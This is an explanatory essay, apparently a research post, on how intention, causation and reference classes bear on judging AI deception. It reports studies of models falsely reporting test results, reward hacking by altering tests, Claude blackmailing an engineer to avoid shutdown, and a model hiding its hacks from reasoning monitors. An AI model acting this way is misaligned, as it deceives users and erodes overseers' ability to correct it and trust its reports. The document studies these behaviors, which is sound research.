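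With other reference policies, the intention can disappear. If we compare always defending with itself, the inequality holds with nothing guaranteed (2.9 ≤ 2.9), so the minimal set of outcomes is empty and the signaler intends nothing. If the reference is always retreating, guaranteeing that the target won't attack raises its value only to 2.1, still below 2.9, because a strong signaler also likes to defend for its own sake. If the causal model had a separate variable for that payoff, we could guarantee it too, and preventing an attack would again be one of two reasons for defending.

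Sahbane and colleagues build the comparison into a training method called shielding. A program starts from a reference policy known to be safe, finds a better-performing policy, and checks whether that policy is deceptive relative to the reference. A policy that passes becomes the new reference. The method found the best honest policy in both games they tried. But the figures above suggest the starting point matters. A policy of always retreating never makes the target think a weak signaler is strong, so it could pass as safe. With that policy as the reference, a check that fixed only the target's decision would find no intention in always defending and would let that deceptive policy through.

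### A reference policy is an option

The definition requires that the agent could have followed the reference policy, regardless of how often anyone does. The signaler in the war game may never have played honestly. It defends in every game, so defending is completely normal by its own record, yet it deceives the target in one game out of ten. The definition uses a reference set, which is a list of alternatives, rather than a reference class, which is a set of cases to count.

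Someone still has to choose which alternatives go in the reference set. The idea of a reference set comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which applied it to single actions. Including every action except the one taken can give the wrong result, as an example in the paper shows. A philanthropist can support five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. He values every school and clinic equally, so he picks the first program. If the second program is in the reference set, guaranteeing the five schools would be enough for him to switch to it, so under the paper's definition he intended to help only the schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intended to help both.

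In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. A second job pays the same and would please his parents. He gets 5 units of utility from the money, 3 from impressing his girlfriend and 2 from pleasing his parents, and working costs him 1. The first job is therefore worth 7 units, the second 6, and not working 0. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, since he would still work if he could get only one of these without working. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. His choice, beliefs and preferences are the same in both comparisons.

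Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the second job as the reference if people expected him to take it, and they say normality can influence the choice of reference. They also allow a prescriptive reference. Suppose a man saves one person when he could have saved two others but would have ruined his new shoes. If we compare this with doing nothing, he intends only to save the person. If we add the more moral option of saving the two to the reference set, he also intends to spare his shoes.

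Choosing a reference policy therefore raises a reference-class problem only if we take the policy from typical behavior. Applying this to language models goes beyond what these papers do, but a developer might judge a new model against its predecessor's behavior, since the records are at hand. If the predecessor always defended, the new model's policy of always defending would be compared with itself, and the comparison would no longer identify an intention. The developer would also have to decide which of the predecessor's conversations to count. If the reference is instead a policy of honest reporting that the model can follow, the comparison doesn't depend on how often any behavior occurs.

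### Intending an outcome implies causing it, in one sense

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. If the reference policy had led to the same outcome in the same setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would have changed nothing, so the minimality condition would have excluded that setting. The reference policy must therefore lead to a different outcome, which is what the but-for test requires. In the war game, a weak signaler that followed the honest policy would have retreated, and the target would have attacked. The result also implies that agents cannot intend outcomes they believe they cannot influence.

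The theorem is about causes in the agent's model of the world, which may be wrong. It also uses the Halpern–Pearl approach without a normality ordering. If we add an ordering based on the signaler's own record, the witness in which the signaler retreats is too abnormal to count, so defending no longer counts as a cause of the target's restraint. The act still meets the three conditions for deception, so the verdict on deception can differ from the verdict on causation.

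### Judging intention from behavior

An outside observer usually does not know an AI model's utilities or its picture of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, behavioral intention, which has no reference set. An agent behaviorally intends an outcome if it would change its policy once the outcome was guaranteed, again subject to minimality. If we guarantee the signaler that there will be no attack, it switches from always defending to the honest policy, so it intended to prevent an attack. The signaler's own response supplies the honest policy, so we do not have to choose it as an alternative. The test still makes a comparison, but between two behaviors of the same agent. It can therefore identify intention even in an agent that misleads people reliably, as long as the agent would stop once it had what it wanted.

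The two definitions agree if the agent maximizes its expected utility under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. These are strong assumptions to make about a language model. The behavioral definition is also very permissive, since anything that adapts can count as having intentions under it, including a thermostat that stops heating when the room is already warm.

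Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When they told it to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple", which fits an intention to elicit that word. The test worked less well in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness. The test assumes that an intervention changes only the outcome it is meant to fix, which is hard to ensure with a prompt.

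Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) also argue, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that we cannot label an act as strategic deception without reasoning about what the agent would have done in other situations. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, that suggests a learned habit. We can vary a model's situation much more easily than a dog's, but a new prompt may change what the model believes or lead it to play a character.

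Shkolnikov ran an experiment of this kind on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading system that had acted on a secret tip about a merger and had to say whether it had received inside information. In one version its manager already knew about the tip, and in the other she did not. He measured how strongly each model favored the concealing answer before any answer was sampled. With the payoff held neutral, that preference was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma, and 13 points higher for Qwen, when the manager did not know. The experiment closely resembles a test of behavioral intention, except that it makes misleading the manager impossible instead of guaranteeing that she is misled.

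The effect depended heavily on the wording of the questions. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive framing, but 8 and 1 with negative framing. In an exploratory comparison, telling the trading system to maximize returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains, which is not how an agent that maximized returns would behave. That result is weak evidence, because the models had not reliably registered the payoffs.

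Shkolnikov also found that giving the models an objective and a motive for concealment had much less effect than also giving them the tactic, which added about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He concludes that his experiments do not show where a deceptive objective comes from when the prompt does not supply it, since the model may have learned it in training. His definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system, and Ward and colleagues likewise attribute intentions to GPT-4 that their prompts gave it.

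## How does changing the reference class change who or what caused a false belief?

How common a statement is can affect how much it counts as a cause of someone's false belief, but it does not settle whether the statement is deception.

Suppose a coding model tells a user that its code passed the tests, although it never ran them. A human reviewer has the job of checking such reports, but skips the check, and the user believes the report. Let D be 1 if the model makes the false report, N be 1 if the reviewer skips the check, and F be 1 if the user ends up with the false belief. A check would have exposed the report, so the false belief requires both acts:

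F = min(D, N).

If D is 0, the model either runs the tests or reports that it hasn't. The equation has the same form as Halpern and Hitchcock's equation for the professor and the assistant who take the last two pens.

The false belief depends on both the model's false report and the reviewer's failure to check it, so the 2005 definition counts both as causes. We can write each world as (D, N, F), where D is 1 if the model makes the false report, N is 1 if the reviewer skips the check, and F is 1 if the false belief forms. The actual world is (1, 1, 1). The only witness for the report is (0, 1, 0), where the model is honest and the reviewer still skips the check. The only witness for the reviewer's omission is (1, 0, 0), where the reviewer catches the false report.

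### Ranking worlds by frequency

Let d be the frequency of false reports and n the frequency of skipped checks, each counted over some reference class. Halpern and Hitchcock give no formula for turning frequencies into a normality ordering. A simple one, which goes beyond their theory, treats the two acts as independent and ranks each world by the product of its frequencies. F obeys the equation in all three worlds, so it does not affect their ranks:

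- actual world: d × n
- witness for the report: (1 − d) × n
- witness for the omission: d × (1 − n)

The report counts as a cause if its witness is at least as normal as the actual world:

(1 − d) × n ≥ d × n.

Dividing by n leaves 1 − d ≥ d, or d ≤ 1/2, so the false report is a cause only if such reports occur in at most half the cases in the reference class. How often reviewers skip the check doesn't matter, because the reviewer skips it in both worlds. By the same reasoning, skipping the check is a cause only if reviewers skip it in at most half the cases (n ≤ 1/2).

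The report outranks the omission if its witness is the more normal of the two:

(1 − d) × n > d × (1 − n).

Multiplying out gives n − dn > d − dn, so n > d. The rarer act is the stronger cause.

The table applies both results with n = 0.20. All the rates are invented. For the pretraining text, d is the share of people describing their code who falsely claim to have tested it. "Runs with failing tests" are sessions in which the code would fail if tested.

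| Reference class for the report | d (invented) | Witness for the report | Witness for the omission | Actual world | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | Both are causes; the omission is stronger |
| Fine-tuning demonstrations | 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.008 | 0.002 | Both are causes; the report is stronger |
| All deployment logs | 0.002 | 0.1996 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | Both are causes; the report is stronger |
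| Logs of runs with failing tests | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.12 | Only the omission is a cause |
| Comparable models on the same task | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.09 | Both are causes; the omission is stronger |

The model, its report and the reviewer are the same in every row. The model's report is the main cause of the false belief when the reference class is the fine-tuning demonstrations, but the reviewer's omission is the main cause when the class is the behavior of comparable models. The two rows for deployment logs could come from the same records, since the narrower class is part of the wider one.

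If false reports and skipped checks each occur in more than half of cases, then under this ranking neither act caused the user's false belief. The two together didn't cause it either, because the world without them is less normal than the actual one. Nothing in the causal model then caused the belief, which is hard to accept and is a reason to doubt that frequencies alone should determine the ranking.

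### What the multiplication adds

Halpern and Hitchcock's own rule is more cautious than the product. If each of two worlds is more typical than the other in some respect, the rule leaves them incomparable unless the modeler has a reason to rank them.

Suppose false reports and skipped checks are both atypical. Each witness replaces one atypical value with a typical one, so both witnesses are more normal than the actual world, and both acts are causes. But one witness has the more typical report and the other has the more typical review, so the two are incomparable and neither act is the stronger cause. The product therefore grades the causes in four rows of the table where the cautious rule does not.

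The verdict in the remaining row, for runs with failing tests, holds without the product. If a value counts as typical when it occurs more than half the time, the false report is typical in those runs. The witness for the report then differs from the actual world only in having a less typical value of D, so it fails the normality test under the cautious rule too.

To grade the two acts without multiplying, a modeler has to compare typicality across variables. In one version of the forest-fire example, Halpern and Hitchcock assume that a dropped match is more atypical than lightning. They separately assume that the absence of a dropped match is more typical than the absence of lightning. The second assumption would follow from the first if these were probabilities, since a rarer event has a more common absence, but it doesn't follow for typicality. If we make the corresponding two assumptions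 about false reports and skipped checks, the false report becomes the stronger cause, as it does under the product when d is less than n.

Frequencies provide both comparisons at once, but only because they measure a machine's honesty and a person's diligence on the same scale. Halpern and Hitchcock allow worlds to be incomparable partly because a modeler may be comparing different kinds of behavior by different people or objects, as here.

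### The reviewer needs a reference class too

The rate n = 0.20 could be the rate for this reviewer, for all the company's reviewers, or for reviews of AI-written code. If we choose a class where n is 0.50, the report becomes the stronger cause in the rows for pretraining text and comparable models, although the model hasn't changed.

People's judgments of how far one party caused an outcome also depend on what the other party was allowed to do. In an experiment by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, people rated from 1 to 7 how far the assistant who took a pen had caused the shortage. The assistant was allowed to take one in both versions. The average rating was 2.51 when the rules forbade the professor to take a pen and 3.53 when they allowed it.

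Strictly, d and n should come from the same class, because the product (1 − d) × n estimates how often an honest report accompanies a skipped check only if both rates describe the same cases. In the first row of the table, d is a share of what people write and n is a share of a company's reviews, so their product is not the frequency of anything. The table keeps n fixed to isolate the effect of d, but in practice a narrower class would often change both. For example, reviewers might be more careful with tasks where tests often fail.

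Within a single class, we can count how often each combination of acts occurs instead of assuming that the acts are independent. The report still outranks the omission exactly when d is less than n, because the actual world's share plus the share of the report's witness is n, and the actual world's share plus the share of the omission's witness is d. But for the report to be a cause at all, false reports must now make up at most half of the *unchecked* cases.

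Suppose reviewers skip the check in 20 of 100 tasks, and the report is false in 12 of those 20 tasks and in 3 of the other 80. Then d is only 0.15, but an honest report and a skipped check occur together in 8 tasks, while a false report and a skipped check, the combination in the actual world, occur together in 12. The report therefore does not count as a cause. This could happen if false reports sounded more confident than honest ones and reviewers tended to skip the check when a report sounded confident.

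### Removing the cutoff at one half

Beckers and Vennekens object that on Halpern and Hitchcock's account, an event with a probability above one half can never be a cause. They describe a contest in which you win a car if a ten-sided die lands below 7. If it doesn't, you throw 100 more times and win only if every throw lands above 1, which almost never happens. Suppose you win on the first throw. The chance of landing below 7 was 0.6, so on Halpern and Hitchcock's account that result didn't cause your win.

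They propose a measure of strength that replaces the cutoff with a gradual effect. Leaving norms aside, the strength of C as a cause of E is

P(no E, if an intervention removes C) × P(no C).

We calculate the first factor in a version of the model that holds some of the actual events fixed. For the first throw, this factor is almost exactly 1, so the throw has a strength of about 0.4.

In the coding example, removing either act is certain to prevent the false belief, so the report has strength 1 − d and the omission 1 − n. The report is again stronger exactly when d is less than n, but a common false report now still counts as a cause. In the logs of runs with failing tests, the report's strength is 0.40 and the omission's is 0.80.

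Beckers and Vennekens also argue for adding up all the witnesses instead of using only the best one. In the coding example, comparable models avoid the false report in 55% of cases. Suppose they admit that they haven't run the tests in 30% and actually run them in 25%. If we treat these as separate values of D, the two witnesses have weights of 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Both are below the actual world's 0.09, so the report stops being a cause merely because we described honesty in more detail. The probabilities still add up to 0.55, so the report's strength does not change on Beckers and Vennekens' measure.

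Their measure also allows a norm to replace a frequency. If the norm is that a model should never report tests it did not run, the calculation uses 0 in place of d, and the report's strength is 1 in every row. If reviewers should never skip a check, the omission's strength is also 1. With both norms in place, the choice of reference class has no effect, but the measure can no longer rank the two acts.

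### A measure based on imagined alternatives

Icard and Knobe (2016) proposed another measure in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, meant to describe how people judge causes. They suggested that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and imagine normal ones more often. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) developed the measure in *Normality and actual causal strength* and tested a new prediction from it.

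To judge whether C caused E, a person first imagines C either happening or not, with probabilities that reflect how normal each is. If C does not happen in the imagined case, the person keeps the other circumstances as they actually were and asks whether E disappears, which tests whether C was necessary. If C does happen, the person lets the other circumstances vary and asks whether E still occurs, which tests whether C was sufficient. The strength of C is the share of imagined cases that pass their test:

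strength of C = P(C = 0) × necessity + P(C = 1) × sufficiency.

The report was necessary for the false belief, because the belief disappears without it, so its necessity is 1. It is sufficient only when the reviewer skips the check, so its sufficiency is n. Its strength is

(1 − d) × 1 + d × n = 1 − d(1 − n).

By the same steps, the omission's strength is 1 − n(1 − d). The report's strength minus the omission's is n − d, so this measure also ranks the report higher exactly when d is less than n. It agrees with the product ranking because each strength is 1 minus the weight of the other's witness, which is d(1 − n) for the omission and n(1 − d) for the report.

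The table uses the same invented rates, again with n = 0.20.

| Reference class for the report | d (invented) | Strength of the report | Strength of the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning demonstrations | 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.802 |
| All deployment logs | 0.002 | 0.9984 | 0.8004 |
| Logs of runs with failing tests | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Comparable models on the same task | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

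There is no cutoff here either. Even if the model made the false report every time, its strength would be n, or 0.20.

The report's strength also increases with n, so in the coding example, a false report becomes a stronger cause if reviewers routinely let such reports through. Icard and colleagues cite an experiment on this effect, in which Alex wins a game only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. People were less inclined to credit the coin when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. The formula gives the coin a strength of about 0.51 in the hard version and 0.99 in the easy one.

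Using plain frequencies in this formula departs from Icard and colleagues' intent, because their probabilities combine how often something happens with whether it ought to happen. They leave open how people combine the two. They cite a study by Roxborough and Cumby (2009) in which faculty members always took pens, against the rules, and assistants never did, though they were allowed to. People still tended to name the faculty member as the cause, not the assistant. A rule against false reports might therefore keep the report's strength high even in a class where such reports are common.

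### When a web page repeats the falsehood

Now take the reviewer out of the story. Suppose the project's web page independently states that the code passed its tests, and the user reads both the page and the model's report. Either would have been enough to convince the user. Let W be 1 if the page makes the false statement, and let w be the frequency of such statements. The equation is now

F = max(D, W).

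As with the lightning and the match, the two causes share a witness, the world without either of them, where (D, W, F) = (0, 0, 0). Their best witnesses are therefore equally normal whatever the frequencies, so the two causes get the same grade under Halpern and Hitchcock's method.

Under the product ranking, this shared witness is normal enough if

(1 − d)(1 − w) ≥ d × w,

which simplifies to d + w ≤ 1. If we invent a rate of 0.20 for w, both statements are causes in all five reference classes. That includes the runs with failing tests, where the report was not a cause when the other act was the reviewer's omission. The shared witness takes away an unusual web page as well as a common false report, and the rarity of the page makes up for how common the report is. The cautious rule does not allow this trade. On that rule, the shared witness is more typical in one respect and less typical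 in another, so it is incomparable with the actual world and neither statement is a cause. The antidote in the coffee failed for the same reason.

Beckers and Vennekens' measure gives both statements a strength of (1 − d)(1 − w), the weight of the shared witness. Making either statement rarer therefore makes both stronger.

The measure based on imagined alternatives gives a very different result. With the page's statement in place, the report was not necessary, so its necessity is 0. It is sufficient whatever the page says, so its sufficiency is 1. Its strength is

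(1 − d) × 0 + d × 1 = d,

and the page's strength is w. The report is now the stronger cause when d is *greater* than w, so the more common statement wins. In the reference class of all deployment logs, the report's strength is 0.002. Icard and Knobe note that necessity is 0 in such cases only if the other cause was actually present. If the page had made no such statement, the report would have had a necessity of 1, and its strength would have been 1 in every reference class.

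Icard and colleagues call this weakening of unusual causes "abnormal deflation", and ran two online experiments to see whether people's judgments show it. Participants read a story in which Billy and Suzy both act and something happens, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused it. In one story, the two enter a room and set off a motion detector, which needs two people in some versions and only one in others. The first experiment varied whether Billy broke a rule or some other prescriptive norm, and the second varied whether his part in the story was statistically unusual. The table gives Billy's average ratings.

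| Billy's part in the story | Both acts needed | Either act enough |
|---|---|---|
| Violates a prescriptive norm | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Follows it | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Statistically unusual | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Statistically usual | 4.58 | 4.67 |

Breaking a norm raised Billy's rating when the outcome needed both acts and lowered it when either was enough. Blame does not easily explain this pattern, since in the second case the person who did wrong got the lower rating. The best-witness grading, which ties the two causes, does not predict the pattern either, though Icard and colleagues leave open whether Halpern and Hitchcock's framework could explain it. The evidence is weaker for statistical norms, which matter most for a reference class. The drop for these norms was 0.78 points, and 110 of the 480 participants had to be excluded for misunderstanding the story.

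The measure also describes how people judge causal strength, and Icard and colleagues do not claim that it captures what causal strength really is. So a low rating for a rare false report would not show that the report did less to convince the user.

If people did use such a measure to assign responsibility, the most favorable reference class for a model would depend on what else went wrong. If a reviewer had skipped a check, a developer who wanted the model's report to look like a minor cause could use runs with failing tests as the reference class, where the report scores 0.52 and the reviewer 0.92. If a web page had repeated the falsehood, the developer could instead use all deployment logs, where the report scores 0.002 and the page 0.20.

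## What do pretraining text and fine-tuning make normal?

We have to decide what counts as a case before we can replace those invented rates with real ones from a model's training, and the decision differs for pretraining text and fine-tuning. Pretraining text records what people chose to write about every subject, and hardly any of it concerns this model. Fine-tuning uses material the developer picked and, often, the model's own attempts at tasks. A tendency to deceive can come from either, and *AI Deception* lists the imitation of training data and badly specified rewards as separate origins.

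### Counting passages

It is hard to measure how often people in pretraining text make false reports about the state of their code. The obvious method is to collect every such report, label each one true or false, and calculate the share that are false. But a successful lie reads just like the truth, so a labeler can spot it only if the text later exposes it. Because novels constantly expose lies and project updates almost never do, the count would include most of the lies that fictional characters tell but miss most of the lies that programmers tell their managers.

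Even perfect labels would give the frequency of lying in text, not in life. People write about the contractor who faked test results but seldom about the thousands who ran the tests and reported the results honestly.

Researchers also have to use crude rules to label a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a list of terms to find documents that discuss AI or that negatively portray intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, a figure that measures how much of the text brings up the subject. To measure how often the machines in those documents lie, someone would have to judge what each one does.

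### The probability a base model assigns

We can also get a number from a base model, which developers have pretrained but not yet fine-tuned. We give it the context x and measure the probability p(A | x) that it continues with the act A.

This is related to counting. In pretraining, the penalty for a continuation y is −log q(y | x), where q is the probability the model gave it. If continuations follow the context x with frequencies f(y | x), the average penalty is

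−Σ f(y | x) log q(y | x), summed over y,

and it is smallest when q equals f. For a context that turns up very often, a well-trained base model's probability should therefore come close to the count. But most contexts of any length never turn up at all. The count is then zero out of zero, whereas the base model still gives an answer, because it generalizes from passages that resemble the context. It measures typicality just where counting fails.

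Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for something very close to this. It is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when a prompt tells it to play a particular character, such as an AI assistant. (Aligned behavior is roughly what the developers want from a model, and misaligned behavior departs from it in harmful ways.) They use the idea to predict and improve behavior, but don't take the further step of using it to rank worlds by normality.

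A standard measured before fine-tuning has one clear advantage over rerunning the released model in the exact context. Under this standard, a habit that fine-tuning instilled doesn't count as normal just because the released model has it.

### People, stories and machines

The base model's probability has no single reference class behind it. Pretraining text contains many kinds of writing, and lying is common in some and rare in others. If g stands for the kind of text that the context seems to belong to, then

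p(A | x) = Σ P(g | x) × p(A | x, g), summed over g.

Suppose people lie in 2% of the relevant passages of workplace writing, characters in thrillers lie in 50%, and machines in writing about AI lie in 70%. These figures are invented, but their ranking is plausible. Workplace writing is mostly sincere reports. Thriller writers usually introduce secrets so that characters can keep or betray them. Writing about AI includes science fiction and technical work on AI safety, which describes deceptive systems because those are the ones that need study.

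A dry prompt might give workplace writing a weight of 0.90, a thriller 0.08 and a story about AI 0.02, which makes the probability of a lie about 7%. A prompt with a looming shutdown and an incriminating email might shift the weights to 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, which raises the probability to just over 50%. This crosses the cutoff of one half, above which the product ranking stops counting the lie as a cause. The wording of the prompt determined the reference class through whatever associations the network had formed, without anyone choosing it.

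In a fictional test, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, other parts of training might have done so, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now favor the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would.

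Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. This fits the idea that fine-tuning shaped the Claude character and left the defaults for other characters mostly unchanged. They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none written to target blackmail, and the rate of misaligned behavior in their tests fell. With a larger set of stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

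These results show that text about AI can change what a model does under pressure. They are weaker evidence that science fiction was the original source of the behavior, since good stories might help regardless of where it came from.

The account suggests that fine-tuning sets the default in the situations it covers and pretraining sets it everywhere else. But someone still has to decide which situations are covered, and a scenario with tools may or may not be similar enough to a chat without them.

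### Changing what the text says about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining text directly. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. The first version got ordinary web text, and the second got the same text without the documents flagged as being about AI. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus documents written by other models, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations for the third version, and behaving well in the same kinds of situation for the fourth.

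The researchers then gave the base models 4,174 short scenarios about subjects including deception, flattery and power-seeking, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In a typical scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to its developers or secretly loyal to the old system's values. Of these scenarios, 2,671 were drawn from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no synthetic document was based on them. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option.

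| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

These numbers show how far a base model's probability can depart from a count. Suppose 45% of the relevant passages in the ordinary text had shown misbehavior, matching the model's rate. If a share m of a corpus's N relevant passages show misbehavior, adding k bad ones raises the share by (1 − m) × k/(N + k), and adding k good ones lowers it by m × k/(N + k). With m = 0.45, the bad documents should have moved the share about 1.2 times as far as the good ones. Instead, the bad documents moved the model's rate by 6 points, and the good ones moved it by 36.

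The order of the text mattered too. Tice and colleagues trained versions with the synthetic documents added only near the end of pretraining. About 500 million tokens of these documents, a tenth of the original amount, changed the base models' choices more than the full amount spread over the whole run. A count over the corpus does not reflect the order of the documents.

All four models then received identical fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The effect of pretraining persisted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. But the model whose pretraining included text about *misbehaving* AIs also did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early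 exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. If that is right, more deception in the pretraining text can lead to less deception in the finished model's behavior.

The models are small by current standards, and choosing between two printed options is very different from lying to someone. Pretraining was also too expensive for the researchers to repeat the runs with different random starting points. These limitations could easily account for a six-point difference, but a 36-point difference is much harder to attribute to them.

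### Demonstrations and preferences

Fine-tuning usually begins with demonstrations, which are good responses written by people or other models for the model to imitate. A developer who searches them for false claims about tests will therefore probably find few. But how often a behavior appears in the demonstrations can be a very poor guide to how often the model will produce it, even though the demonstrations look like a good standard.

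Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They removed every transcript in which the AI used the unethical way, so the frequency of bad acts in the training data was zero. On similar tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the model's rate of bad acts fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions to think about ethics and be open, and deleted the instructions before training. The frequency of bad acts in the training data was still zero, but the model's rate fell to about 3%. The new responses gave reasons for refusing, while many of the earlier ones had ignored the opportunity.

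So two sets of demonstrations with the same frequency of an act left the model with very different tendencies to perform it. In a third set, the frequency wasn't defined, because the user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Three million tokens from this set worked as well as 85 million tokens of the AI resisting temptation.

A model can also pick up acts that its fine-tuning never showed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers with bad advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model proposed robbing a bank. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, then fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, and the malicious answers stopped. If the first stage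 used 6,000 examples, the size of their code dataset, about 97% of the examples across the two stages were insecure code. Counting both stages together would make writing insecure code normal for a model that had just stopped giving malicious answers.

After training a model on demonstrations, developers often use preference comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. It isn't obvious how to count frequency in this data. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain an honest report and a false one, and the raters choose the honest report 900 times. False reports make up half of all the responses, but only because someone built the pairs that way. They make up a tenth of the chosen responses, which is more informative, but that share depends on what raters thought was better, so it is closer to a prescriptive norm than to a statistical one.

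It is also limited by the raters' judgment. A rater who can't run the code may prefer the confident claim that it passed. Developers commonly train a preference model to imitate raters' choices and score new responses, and it can make the same mistakes. When Kutasov and colleagues used a preference model to select their transcripts, the results were worse than the 15% they got by removing the bad acts. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in those situations.

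### The model's own training episodes

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. Nobody writes the episodes in advance, so they can contain many acts that appear in no demonstration. If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

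Wang and colleagues studied a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to hack the tests used to grade its code on programming tasks. The grader ran the tests but didn't detect when the model had changed them. By the end of training, the model hacked the tests in around 80% of its attempts. A copy trained on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but with a stricter grader, attempted a hack almost 0% of the time.

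They also tested whether the habit spread to deception by asking the model questions that required tools it didn't have. Confidently stating an answer anyway is very close to reporting the result of a test one never ran. These false answers became more common during training under the weak grader and less common under the strict one. The hacking model also became more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. Yet the weak grader had caused a narrower problem than general malice, since both copies scored 0% on the researchers' main test of misalignment, which measures malicious or illegal suggestions.

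GPT-4o also became more deceptive about tools after fine-tuning on 6,000 synthetic demonstrations of cheating on tests. Wang and colleagues searched the fine-tuned model for features, which are directions in its internal activity that correspond to recognizable themes. One feature responds strongly to conversations where one character lies to another. Artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made false answers about tools more common. GPT-4o seems to have already had a representation of lying, probably from pretraining text, that fine-tuning made more active. If so, pretraining and fine-tuning can both be part of the explanation for the same lie.

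The importance of each stage may also differ between behaviors and between developers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in an informal update that pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations, not reinforcement learning, seem to account for most of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models. The team doesn't extend this to other models and expects it could change in future versions of Gemini. The demonstrations might therefore be the more informative reference class for Gemini, while the episodes clearly are for the hacking version of o3-mini.

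Even if the training episodes are the reference class, we still have to decide which ones to count. If the rate of hacking rose steadily from zero to 80%, it would average 40% over the whole run and 76% over the last tenth. Under the product ranking, an act with a frequency of 40% can be a cause of a false belief, but an act with a frequency of 76% cannot. The finished model behaves more like it did in the last episodes, but the early ones are equally part of its training.

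A hack is not necessarily a deception, since it may exploit a grading program without misleading any person. To measure how often the model deceives, a developer would need to count separately the episodes in which it also misdescribed what it had done.

### Counting only what the detector sees

Measuring any of these frequencies requires detecting the act. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to check whether a solution was honest. This works as long as the reasoning mentions any shortcut the model took.

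*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also penalized what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after the reasoning had been hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was responsible.

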